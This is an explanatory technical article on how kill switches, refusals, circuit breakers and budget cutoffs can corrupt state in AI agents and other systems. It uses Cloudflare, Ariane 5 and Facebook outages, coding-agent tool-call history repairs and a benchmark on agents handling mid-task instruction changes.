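# When Stopping an AI System Breaks It: Kill Switches, Refusals, Circuit Breakers and Budget Cutoffs

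## What a stop interrupts in an AI system

A stop mechanism is anything that ends or blocks an AI system's work before the work would end by itself. Examples include stop buttons, safety filters that decline requests, spending limits, and switches that disable a whole service. Operators have good reason to add them, since software that runs unattended can waste money or repeat a mistake thousands of times. But a stop can also cause problems. If the system stops after charging a customer but before recording the charge, the customer may pay twice. Another program may treat a file as complete when the system stopped halfway through writing it.

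A stop matters a great deal for an agent but little for a chatbot that only answers questions, since a user who gets half an answer can ask again. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses actions, sees their results and continues. Its work leaves traces in several places, and most stops act on only one or two of those places.

### The loop

A language model by itself can only produce text. An ordinary program around it, called the scaffold or harness, sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions it requests, keeps the history and enforces limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "edit this file". If the reply is a tool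 call, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies without a tool call.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks Claude, the company's model, to fix some failing tests. Claude requests a test run, and the scaffold returns three failures. Claude then reads two files. In the next round it edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass, and it ends the job with a closing message. A limit of two rounds would have stopped the job before the edit, wasting some money but harming nothing. A stop between the edit and the second test run would be worse, because the code would have changed and nobody would know whether the change worked.

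The model has no memory between rounds. It works from the session history, the stored record of messages, tool calls and results that the scaffold sends back at each step, so an error in the history affects what the model does next. Each tool call carries an identifier, and its result must carry the same one. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a request that contains a tool call without its result fails with an error. If a scaffold stops after storing the call but before storing the result, it can't continue the conversation until someone repairs the history.

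Tool calls also have side effects, which are changes outside the model that no history contains and that remain after the model stops. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the edited code, and the closing message is just a report on it.

### Where the state lives

Engineers use the word "state" for everything a system has to remember or has already changed. An agent's state sits in four places.

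Model output in progress is the most fragile thing a stop interrupts. Models generate text piece by piece, so a stop during generation leaves half a sentence or half a tool call. Losing this usually does little harm, since the scaffold can send the request again. The exception involves the cache of intermediate calculations that a server may keep to avoid reprocessing the whole prompt each time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests on seven families of openly available models in which the server kept this cache after an aborted attempt. The retained cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the discarded text no longer appeared in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that hold a session open across the abort.

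The session history lasts longer if the scaffold saves it in time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, argues that a scaffold should log any call with side effects before the tool starts. Otherwise, a crash can leave the side effects in place with no record of the call in the history.

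Files and processes on the machine where the agent works come next, including edited code, half-written folders and commands still running. Outside services, such as payment processors, mail servers and other companies' databases, come last. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, treats these services as the hard case. It notes that payments and sent messages often can't be literally undone, because the agent doesn't own the system that holds them. Of the 435 works it examined, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism.

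Joshi tested how far a stop gets through these four places by pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop scaffold. The scaffold immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command kept running and finished its side effect. About 30 seconds later, the scaffold exited with code 0, which by convention means success. This happened in all three runs. Similarly, when a command reached its three-second time limit, the scaffold reported a timeout while the command ran to the end. Killing the scaffold's engine outright did stop the command, again in all three runs.

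That is one scaffold, tested by its builder, and it can't tell anyone how common the fault is. But the standards and toolkits that developers build on promise surprisingly little. *Airlock* (2026) compares their built-in controls:

- A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to each other, attempts a cancellation without guaranteeing that it succeeds.
- The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, permits the receiver of a cancel request to ignore it.
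- OpenAI's Agents SDK cancels asynchronous tools the next time they pause to wait for something. It does not stop synchronous ones, which hold up the program until they finish.

Undoing the work afterwards has similar gaps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the program copies each file before editing it, so that a user can rewind. These checkpoints, or saved states from which an interrupted run can resume, cover only file changes, and nothing comparable exists for databases, deployments or other remote systems. Even on the local disk, a rewind does not reverse changes made by shell commands or, in most cases, by helper agents, according to other Anthropic documentation. Users can also rewind the conversation while keeping the current code, or rewind the code while keeping the conversation. Both choices can be sensible, but they leave a conversation that no longer matches the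 files on disk.

### Four kinds of stop

A kill switch is a control that immediately disables a running component, agent or service from outside. In its simplest form, it does this regardless of which step the work has reached.

A refusal is a response in which the model, or a safety classifier monitoring it, declines to continue. Model interfaces attach a stop reason to each response, a field that records why generation ended. In Anthropic's interface, a refusal by a safety classifier arrives as a successful response with "refusal" in that field, so a program that checks only for errors will treat it as an answer.

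A circuit breaker, named after the electrical device, is a software component that stops sending requests to a failing service and later tests whether the service has recovered. When it does this, the agent keeps running but loses a service it depends on, possibly in the middle of a job.

A budget cutoff automatically stops a run when it reaches a limit on tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), steps, time or money. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has separate labels for running out of turns, total tokens and output tokens, and another for when the model could not finish a single reply within its length limit. Its documentation describes that last case as unrecoverable within the current loop. Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit on turns or spending unless the developer adds one. When such a limit ends a run, the result has an error label and no final text,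 but it includes the session's identifier so that a developer can resume the work.

Real scaffolds have more exits than these. Joshi lists eight ways an agent's turn can end, and only one is finishing the job. If the scaffold doesn't record how a run ended, a finished run and an unfinished one look the same afterwards.

### What a badly timed stop leaves behind

The damage comes in three forms, which often turn up together.

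State is corrupted when one of the four places becomes unusable or no longer matches the others. The tool call without a result is a small example, since the one missing entry blocks the whole conversation.

Restarting a stopped agent can make it repeat work. Suppose a scaffold saves a checkpoint, the agent then makes a payment, and the run stops. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) analyses this failure and finds no general mechanism that ties arbitrary outside effects to an agent's checkpoints. Databases solved the equivalent problem for data under their own control, but an agent uses whatever outside services its task requires.

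Malformed output is output that a stop has cut short or broken. A reply that hits its token limit can end inside a tool call, and Anthropic advises resending the request with a higher limit. That works if the scaffold detects the cutoff. In one of Joshi's tests, the connection closed without a stop reason, and the scaffold displayed and stored the partial text as a complete answer. This seems worse than a crash, because someone would notice a crash.

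### Failing safely, and the alternatives

In older branches of engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm and someone can restart it or take it over. A car parked off the road with its handbrake on is in a safe state. The European Union's AI Act adopts the idea and calls for stop controls that bring high-risk systems to "a halt in a safe state".

A fail-safe system ends up in a safe state when it fails or is stopped. In a truck, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a leak in the line applies them. In a fail-deadly system, the failure or stop itself causes the harm. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where it describes forces that will retaliate even after losing their commanders. A household example is a cellar pump with no battery, which stops during a flood if the storm also cuts the power.

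Fail-open and fail-closed are narrower terms for what a gate or filter does when it breaks. A fire exit with a magnetic lock fails open because a power cut releases the door, while a motorised gate that stays locked in a power cut fails closed. If an AI system's safety filter crashes, it can fail open and let every request through unchecked, or fail closed and block them all. *Airlock* records that in CrewAI, a framework for building agents, some errors in the hook that runs before a tool call fail open.

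A fail-closed system is not always fail-safe, because the safe behaviour depends on what is being shut out. A gate that locks when it fails keeps out burglars, but it also keeps out the fire brigade.

### A job in four steps

Suppose a company sells a software upgrade and has an agent deliver it. The agent charges the customer's card, opens a ticket to tell support staff about the change, deploys the update to the customer's account, and emails a confirmation. Each step is a single tool call to a different outside service. In the table, the stop falls between steps, and someone then reruns the whole job from the beginning with no safeguards.

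| Last step finished | What the stop leaves | What a full rerun adds |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the customer | The customer has paid and has nothing to show for it | A second charge |
| Open a ticket | Staff see a ticket for an update that hasn't happened | A second charge and a duplicate ticket |
| Deploy the update | The customer has the update and no confirmation | The same, plus a second deployment on top of the first |
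| Email a confirmation | All the work is complete, though the run may look unfinished if the scaffold never recorded its end | All four steps again, including a second email |

In every row the agent is idle, so an operator who only wanted it to stop would call the stop a success. Stopping earlier isn't always better. The customer is worse off if the agent stops after the first step than if it stops after the third.

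Any of the four kinds of stop can cause the interruptions in these rows. An operator responding to an unrelated alarm might hit the kill switch after the charge. A circuit breaker might block calls to the ticket system during an outage. The token budget might run out just before the deployment, or a safety classifier might flag something in the email.

Stops inside a step are harder to handle. Suppose the scaffold sends the charge request but stops before the reply arrives. *Safe to Resume?* points out that a payment service can commit a charge before the agent has any durable record of the result. The session history then looks the same whether or not the customer paid. After a crash, Joshi's scaffold fills such a gap with a stand-in result saying that the outcome is unknown and that the model should check before repeating the call. An idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that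 repeats take effect only once, would make it safe to retry the charge, but only if the payment service supports such keys and the scaffold saved this one before it stopped.

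## Kill switches and hard limits that crash the software around them

In the examples so far, the stop worked and the harm came from its timing. But the code that stops a system can also have bugs, and some stay hidden for years because that code seldom runs. The best-documented cases come from large internet companies and a rocket, whose operators published detailed accounts of the failures. One involved a machine-learning model and none involved an agent, but the kill switches and limits work much like those around agents.

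### A kill switch that broke the firewall

Cloudflare runs a network of servers that stand between websites and their visitors. Each request goes first to a program called a proxy, which checks it for attacks and then passes it to the website. Cloudflare estimates that roughly 20 percent of websites use its services (Krebs on Security, 2025), so a bug in the proxy can take down many unrelated sites at once.

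The outage of 5 December 2025 began when Cloudflare tried to protect those sites from a newly disclosed, serious vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds the content of each request in memory while it looks for attacks, and engineers began gradually raising the space for this from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). During the change, they noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off with a kill switch.

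The firewall works through lists of rules. Each rule has a filter, which selects some requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" makes the proxy run a second list of rules. The testing tool depended on a rule in the main list that used this action to run a separate list of test rules. Cloudflare's kill switch is meant to disable a misbehaving rule quickly. Engineers had used it in several earlier incidents and followed their standard procedure this time, but they had never applied it to an "execute" rule.

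At first the kill switch worked as intended, and the proxy skipped the rule without running the test list. The proxy then reached three lines of code that collect the results. If the rule's action is "execute", these lines look up what the test list produced and store it in the rule's "execute" record. The rule's action was still "execute", but the proxy had never created the record because it had skipped the rule. This version of the proxy is written in Lua, which raises an error when a program tries to look inside something that doesn't exist, so the visitor got an error page instead of the website.

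The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. For about 25 minutes, sites that used both the older version of the proxy and Cloudflare's standard firewall rules returned almost nothing but errors. The affected customers account for about 28 percent of the company's HTTP traffic. The newer proxy, written in Rust, didn't have the bug.

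The three lines had contained this mistake for many years. They worked whenever an "execute" rule ran normally, and the kill switch worked on the other kinds of rule that engineers had tried. The code failed only when engineers applied the kill switch to an "execute" rule. Tests that covered each feature separately would have passed, and no past emergency had required using both together.

The mistake spread so fast because Cloudflare didn't release configuration, the settings that control how its software behaves, as gradually as new software. New software goes first to employees' traffic and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system reverses the release if errors rise. *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan Cloudflare published two weeks after the outage, explains that a component called Quicksilver delivers settings to 90 percent of servers within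 seconds. Customers want that speed when they're blocking an attacker, and engineers want it from a kill switch. But the kill switch therefore bypassed the checks that would probably have caught its bug, while Cloudflare was slowly releasing the larger memory buffer, which looks like the riskier change.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post by the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein, still defends kill switches. Systems will always misbehave in ways nobody planned for, and engineers have a better chance of coping if they can change a system while it is running. But kill switches also add complexity, which causes failures of its own.

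### A limit with no plan for exceeding it

Seventeen days earlier, a hard limit had caused a longer outage at the same company. Cloudflare's chief executive describes it in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). The company's Bot Management service uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a person or a program sent each request. The model needs a file listing its "features", the traits of a request that it uses as inputs. A database query produces a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to all its servers. To keep the proxy fast, engineers reserve memory for the features in advance, and they had capped the number at 200, well above the roughly 60 that the model used.

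At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the database permissions, which made a second set of tables visible. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying the database, so it now returned columns from both sets of tables. The duplicates pushed the feature file over its limit of 200 entries. When the newer proxy loaded the file, the limit check returned an error. The surrounding code called `unwrap` on the result, a Rust shortcut that crashes the program if the result is an error. Every request that depended on Bot Management then failed.

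The cap prevented the file from taking up too much memory, but the code's only response to an oversized file was to crash. It could have rejected the file and kept using the previous one, which would have left customers with working websites and a slightly outdated bot detector.

The failure was also hard to diagnose. Engineers were updating the database cluster one part at a time, so the query sometimes ran on a part that still gave the right answer. For a while the network kept recovering and failing as good and bad files went out. This looked like an attack, especially since Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down too. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, but some services didn't recover until 17:06. During the outage, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login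 page relied on another Cloudflare product that was also down.

The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores* documentation, scores run from 1 for a request that is almost certainly automated to 99 for one that almost certainly comes from a person. Zero means that no score exists, but a rule that blocks everything below 30, for example, will also block a zero. Prince writes that customers with rules against bots would have seen large numbers of false positives, meaning that their sites turned real people away.

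Prince's list of repairs included more global kill switches. A switch that turned off Bot Management could have shortened the November outage considerably. The December failure is a reason to test such a switch on every kind of component it can disable.

### When every copy stops at once

A crash on one server usually does little harm, because the others take over. Cloudflare lost this protection by giving all its servers the same bad input. A system can also lose it when the stop mechanism works exactly as specified, as happened on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996.

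The Ariane 5 rocket had two guidance units, which measured its orientation and movement. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the backup, but both ran identical software, nearly the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, describes how both units failed about 37 seconds after the start of ignition. The software was converting a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, and the number had grown past 32,767, the largest value that format can hold. Designers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor and partly because they believed the values would stay within bounds. This value had done so on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five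 times as fast.

The rocket could have survived an error like this. Lions concludes that "it was the decision to cease the processor operation which finally proved fatal." The specification required a unit to respond to any software error by reporting a failure, saving the details and shutting down its processor. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, where the other unit is probably healthy, but a design error affects both units. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

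The failed unit then sent diagnostic information to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The computer wrongly calculated that the rocket was badly off course and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered, broke up in the airflow and self-destructed. Like the bot score of zero, the diagnostic pattern meant that no measurement was available, but the program that received it could not distinguish it from a real measurement.

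The calculation that failed was no longer useful after liftoff. It aligned the guidance unit before launch, but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had required a quick restart if the countdown paused at the last moment. Ariane 4 had used this feature once, in 1989. Engineers never tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory, and their full flight simulations used software models in place of the real units. The Lions report recommends that sensors never stop sending their best estimates.

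During Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021, one automatic stop failed and another worked as designed but made the outage worse. During routine maintenance, someone ran a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that connects the company's data centres. The command accidentally disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook (2021) explains that an audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

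The company's name servers translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use, and they announce to the rest of the internet how they can be reached. A name server that can't contact the data centres withdraws its announcement. When only one site loses its connection, this sends users to a site that still works. This time every site had lost contact, so all the name servers withdrew their announcements. They were still running, but nobody outside could find them.

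Many of the tools that engineers would have used to fix the problem also depended on those name servers. Remote access was down, so Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them further. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* dates the outage from about 11:39 a.m. US Eastern time to that evening. Facebook had never practised losing the backbone, but its drills for losing a service, a data centre or a whole region helped it to restart without overloading its electrical systems.

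A guidance unit that shuts itself down, or a name server that withdraws from service, relies on a healthy copy elsewhere. Neither design included a check that one existed.

### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare's December 2025 plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small", had three main parts. The company would roll out configuration changes gradually, as it already did with software. Engineers would review how each important service behaves when something it depends on fails. They would also make their own tools easier to access in an emergency, because security controls had slowed the response to both outages.

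Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (1 May 2026) reports that the work is complete. The company built Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it in stages, monitors the effects and reverses it automatically if something goes wrong. Teams can use it for data files like the one in November and for control settings like the one in December. If a service can't read a new configuration, it should now keep the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. Where that isn't possible, engineers have decided case by case whether the service should fail open or closed. The company also set up backup access to 18 key internal services and ran a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April. AI reviewers now check code against engineering rules, one of which bans `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts.

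Cloudflare says these measures would have prevented both outages. This is convincing for November, since a proxy that keeps its old feature file is unaffected by any fault in the new one. Falling back to the old configuration would have helped less in December, because the new setting was valid and the bug was in the code that acted on it. Gradual release would probably have worked in that case, because the errors began immediately and affected nearly every request to the sites concerned.

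But gradual release can only find bugs in code that runs during the release, as a failure at Google Cloud in June 2025 showed. Google had added new checks to Service Control, the program that enforces limits on customers' usage, and released them region by region. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata reposted on its status page, the faulty code never ran during the rollout because only a particular kind of policy change would trigger it. The new code came with a "red button" to turn it off. Two weeks later, according to the account quoted in Willison (2025), a policy with blank fields entered the database, and copies reached every region within seconds instead of being released gradually. Service Control then crashed repeatedly all over the world.

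Releasing changes in stages also slows them down, and a kill switch that takes an hour to reach every server is much less useful in an emergency. Cloudflare argues that near-instant changes are rarely necessary, and writes in its completion report that "most" internal configuration changes now go out in stages. The report doesn't include a figure for how long an urgent kill switch takes.

The repair work itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated task that replaced a risky manual procedure for removing customers' blocks of internet addresses. The task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent that filter without a value. The server ignored the filter and returned every block, and the task began deleting them all. An engineer shut it down 50 minutes after the damage began.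 By then about 1,100 blocks had disappeared from the internet, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare.

Stopping the task was right, but it left the records partly deleted. Some customers had only lost the announcement that made their addresses reachable, and they could restore it themselves. Others had also lost some or all of the settings that connected those addresses to Cloudflare's services. For the worst affected, engineers had to send new configuration to every machine at the edge of the network. The incident lasted six hours and seven minutes, most of it spent on recovery. Tuber and Trumic say the company will add an automatic stop for deletions that happen too fast or too widely. This should leave less to repair, although it too will interrupt jobs partway through.

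Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, points out that Cloudflare was already building a way to restore earlier states quickly, but it wasn't ready. The original risk remains while such repairs are under way.

### When a filter should fail open

In its account of the 5 December outage, Cloudflare promised to replace what it called "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic". If a configuration file was corrupt, the proxy would fall back on a known-good state or let traffic through without a bot score. This seems a good trade for bot detection, because a website can usually tolerate some unwanted bots for an hour more easily than being offline.

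A security filter is a harder case because failing open exposes the sites behind it. During the November outage, some customers routed their traffic around Cloudflare to get their sites back, in effect failing open by hand. Aaron Turner of IANS Research, a security research firm, told Krebs on Security that several prominent sites did so for about eight hours. Attackers could see from public address records that the filter was gone. Turner said some of the sites may have been vulnerable without it because their developers had relied on Cloudflare to catch common attacks. One company he was working with recorded a huge increase in log entries and didn't yet know how much of it was malicious. Attackers had plenty of time to act, but this isn't evidence that they broke into any of the sites.

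On 5 December, Cloudflare was changing its firewall because attackers wanted to exploit the React vulnerability. If the firewall had failed open when it hit the bug, letting all traffic through, sites would have stayed online without protection in the week they most needed it. For a site running the vulnerable software, that might well have been worse than 25 minutes offline, though a site with nothing to exploit would have been better off staying up. Cloudflare expects to let customers choose for some services, which makes sense because they know more about what sits behind the filter.

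Failing open also gives attackers a reason to crash the filter. Anyone who finds a request that crashes it can send that request, and their later requests will go through unchecked. If the filter fails closed, crashing it doesn't let them through, but they can still use the crash to take the site offline.

Other Cloudflare services show that the right choice depends on what the service does. In November, the company's email filter lost one of its sources of information but kept delivering mail, with somewhat worse spam detection and, by Prince's account, no critical effect on customers. Access, which controls who can log in to companies' internal applications, failed closed. People without an existing session got an error page, and none of them reached the application. This locked out many legitimate employees, but letting everyone in would have defeated the purpose of a login system.

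The same choice applies to an agent's safety filter. A filter that only checks the tone of outgoing emails can reasonably fail open, but one that approves payments should fail closed, even though the agent may then be unable to finish a job it has started.

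## Interrupting an agent in the middle of a task

Users watching an agent work sometimes want to stop it, perhaps because it has opened the wrong file or because they forgot to mention something. Most coding agents let the user press a key and type a new instruction. Timeouts and lost connections interrupt the work in much the same way. The scaffold then has to continue from a session history that ends partway through a step. Sometimes the model's interface rejects that history. In other cases the conversation continues, but the agent keeps following the old plan after the user has changed it.

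### How one missing result blocks a conversation

Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* says that the result of a tool call must carry the right identifier and come in the very next message, before any text. If the model requests three tools at once, the scaffold has to return three results.

A call without a result is an orphaned call. Suppose an agent is deploying a software update when the user presses stop and then asks whether it worked. The scaffold has stored the call but has no result for it. The table shows the history the scaffold would send next and one way to repair it.

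| Entry | Interrupted history | Repaired history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request to deploy the update | The same |
| 2 | The model's call to the deployment tool, with identifier A17 | The same |
| 3 | The user's question about whether it worked | A result for A17, stating that the run was interrupted and the outcome is unknown, followed by the user's question |

The interrupted history fails because the user's question appears where the tool call's result should be. Anthropic's interface returns a 400 error, which means the request is invalid. Retrying or rephrasing the question doesn't help, because every new request includes the call without its result. This happens even if the deployment succeeded.

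### Broken histories in coding agents

Anthropic's May 2026 documentation for Claude Code lists three error messages for conversation histories in which tool calls, results and the model's reasoning no longer match. The usual cause is an interrupted tool call or a turn that someone edited while the model was still writing it.

The most detailed account comes from OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. altendky (2026), in *fix(session): fix root causes and reconstruction of tool_use/tool_result mismatch (#16749)*, traced one broken conversation through the program's database. The agent was about to write a file when the connection failed. OpenCode recorded the call as aborted, without its arguments, and tried again 96 seconds later. Because the failure had prevented OpenCode from saving its usual end-of-step marker, it added the second attempt to the same record as the first. When it later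 rebuilt the history for the model, a single message contained some text, the aborted call, more text and the successful call. The text after the aborted call broke the rule that a call must be followed immediately by its result.

The interruption in this case came from a brief network problem, not from anyone pressing stop. The system automatically retried, and the second attempt wrote the file successfully, but the retry left the conversation permanently unable to continue.

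altendky proposed three changes. OpenCode would record a tool's error even if it arrived before the program had marked the tool as running. It would write the missing end-of-step marker before retrying. It would also insert missing boundaries when it rebuilt a history, which would rescue conversations that were already damaged. Even this may not cover everything. In a comment on the proposal, the AI model GPT-5.4 reported a case in which every call had finished and had a stored result, yet Anthropic's interface still rejected the rebuilt history. Condensing the conversation didn't get rid of the faulty turn.

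A similar failure can occur when a reply is cut off between the model's reasoning and its answer. Users of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported in spring 2026 that long replies from Claude models lost their connection at this point, after about two minutes. Antigravity saved the reasoning without an answer, but Anthropic's interface doesn't accept a model's message that ends with reasoning, so every later message in the conversation failed. Each attempt used up some of the user's quota. Users had to go back to an earlier point or start again.

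Other products have had the same problem. In *Trying to resume interrupted conversation with Calude code execution block*, a support thread for the chat program BoltAI, Daniel Nguyen of the BoltAI team announces a fix and calls the problem "a pretty common issue". A customer of Vapi, a service for building voice agents, listed nine affected phone calls in *Anthropic pipeline errors*. Bug reports can't show how often interruptions break a history, because nobody reports the ones that go smoothly. But several teams made this mistake independently, which suggests it is easy to make.

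### Repairing the history

A scaffold can repair an orphaned call by adding a stand-in result, as in the table. It can also delete the call, or rewind the conversation to a checkpoint from before the problem began.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, has used the first two methods. It originally added a stand-in result wherever one was missing, which works if the call is complete. But if the connection drops while the model is still writing the call, the scaffold may store only a fragment. Adding results for these fragments caused the opposite error, in which Anthropic's interface rejected a result because it matched no call.

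The developers responded with *fix(agents): skip tool extraction for aborted/errored assistant messages (#4598)*, which made OpenClaw leave a message unchanged if it had ended in an error or an abort, and delete any results that followed it. One of the four tests they wrote started with an aborted call and its partial result, and checked that the result was deleted. Because the call stayed in the history, the repair could turn a call with a matching result into a call with no result.

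Sessions then failed with the original error on every request until a person reset them. A later change, *fix(repair): strip tool_use blocks from error/aborted messages instead of skipping*, deletes the calls from aborted messages. It keeps any text the model wrote and inserts a placeholder if nothing is left. The earlier tests missed the fault because they didn't check whether an aborted message still contained its call. A test that applied the pairing rule to the repaired history would have caught it.

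A result can also be left without its call. When OpenClaw shortened a long history, it sometimes dropped the message containing the call and kept the result. OpenClaw's *fix: remove orphaned tool_results during compaction pruning* therefore runs the repair again each time the program drops a chunk of messages. Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts AI models, also checks for results without calls. A bug report in the Drupal website software project, *Multi-tool agents fail with toolResult/toolUse block mismatch*, quotes a Bedrock error about a message with more results than the previous turn had calls.

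According to *Agent: repair malformed tool calls and session files*, OpenClaw repairs the pairing only in the copy of the history that it prepares for the model and leaves the saved transcript unchanged. This seems wise because developers can still see what happened, and a better repair can rescue an old conversation. But the repair has to work every time, because the fault is still in the file.

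### When the repaired history is false

The interface checks only that calls and results match, so it will accept a false stand-in result. For example, a scaffold might replace a missing result with "cancelled by the user", which would have been false in Joshi's tests, where the aborted command finished anyway. A model that reads that a deployment was cancelled may reasonably start another one.

OpenClaw's placeholder for a missing tool result is worded more carefully. *Session Transcript Corruption*, a set of notes on the program, gives the text as "missing tool result in session history", which is true whether or not the action happened. Joshi's version seems better still, because it also includes an instruction to check before repeating the call.

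Deleting the call can mislead the model even more, since the model then has no sign that it tried. Deletion is harmless if the call broke off while the model was writing it, because the scaffold can't have run an unfinished call. But if the call was complete, the tool may have started. OpenClaw's developers knew this could happen, since they wrote their test with the partial result for that case. Deleting both the call and the result would hide an action that had already begun.

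The right repair therefore depends on how far the call got. A scaffold can safely delete an unfinished call, but it should keep a complete one and add a result saying that the outcome is unknown. If several calls were running at once, it should also keep the results that did arrive. he-yufeng proposed this for Strands Agents in *fix: prune stale tool results during session repair*, with placeholder results only for the calls that had none. None of these repairs can show whether the action took effect, which can only be checked in the system it acted on.

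In May 2026, Anthropic advised Claude Code users to fix the problem by rewinding to an earlier checkpoint. This is simple and works even if nobody understands what went wrong with the history. But the user loses whatever came after the checkpoint, and the model no longer has a record of actions whose effects may remain.

By November 2026, Claude Code could avoid much of this damage when a connection failed. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program resends the request if no part of the reply was complete. If the model had finished some text or a tool call, the program doesn't resend, because the same call could then run twice. It keeps the finished parts, discards the unfinished one, runs any complete calls and continues from their results. The user sees a notice that the response may be incomplete. In an unattended run, if the interrupted reply contains text but no tool calls,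 the program asks the model to continue, up to three times in a row.

Automatic continuation can go wrong if the program misidentifies an interruption. In April 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor reported in *Cursor automatically injects "Your previous response was interrupted" after every response* that the editor treated complete answers as interrupted and prompted the model to continue after each one. The user couldn't stop the resulting loop from the editor's interface.

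### Following a plan that the user has changed

Even with a valid history, an agent may not adapt properly to an interruption. It made its plan under the old instructions, and the web pages and files it was working on still reflect them. If the agent keeps following that plan after the user has changed the task, the plan is called stale.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate websites. The test is based on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of site: a forum, a code-hosting service, an online shop, a shop's administration pages and a map. An agent has up to 30 rounds per task, and a program checks whether it succeeded.

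The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite each task as an opening request and a later message, then reviewed the results by hand. The later message took one of three forms:

- An addition supplies a missing detail, such as the starting point of a route.
- A revision corrects a mistake in the opening request, such as a wrong date.
- A retraction removes a condition that the user no longer wants.

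In each case, the two messages together were meant to lead to the same answer as the original task, but the opening request alone was not. The researchers first ran the agent on the opening request without interruption. They then replayed its actions up to a chosen point, usually 60 percent of the way through, inserted the new message and let the agent continue.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of the six models completed correctly after the interruption.

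| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 54 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 41 | 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | 27 | 26 | 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 | 18 | 19 |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The scores also don't measure how much harm the interruptions did. The comparison runs received only the opening request, so agents did badly, with success rates of 5 percent or less for revisions. A fairer comparison would give the agent the full instructions from the start. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether Opus failed 45 percent of the addition tasks because of the interruption or because the tasks were hard.

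The retractions are better evidence. Agents that never heard about the change still reached the right final answer in 13 to 30 percent of these tasks, so the later message wasn't always as necessary as the researchers intended. Opus succeeded in 50 tasks without an interruption, but failed six of those when the user interrupted. Mistral Large 3 succeeded in 21 and failed 10 of those when interrupted. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since agents don't behave identically each time, but an interruption does seem able to make an agent fail a task it would otherwise complete.

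In one of the map tasks, for example, the user asks an agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent has already entered a starting point in the city centre and requested the route when the user adds that the trip should start from Randyland, an art museum. In the failed run, the agent never properly changes the "From" field, so its answer still depends on the old starting point. In the successful run, it edits the field and recalculates the route before answering. The new instruction was in the history both times, but the map page was out of date until the agent changed it.

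Agents that recovered usually did so within about ten actions of the interruption, after which success rates levelled off. When the new message added to the task, the average number of actions hardly changed, but agents wrote more, ranging from 38 extra tokens per task for Qwen3 to about 1,700 for Haiku. Most of Haiku's extra writing was in tasks that it failed with or without the new message. These results suggest that an agent still struggling well after an interruption is unlikely to succeed, and that a person should probably step in.

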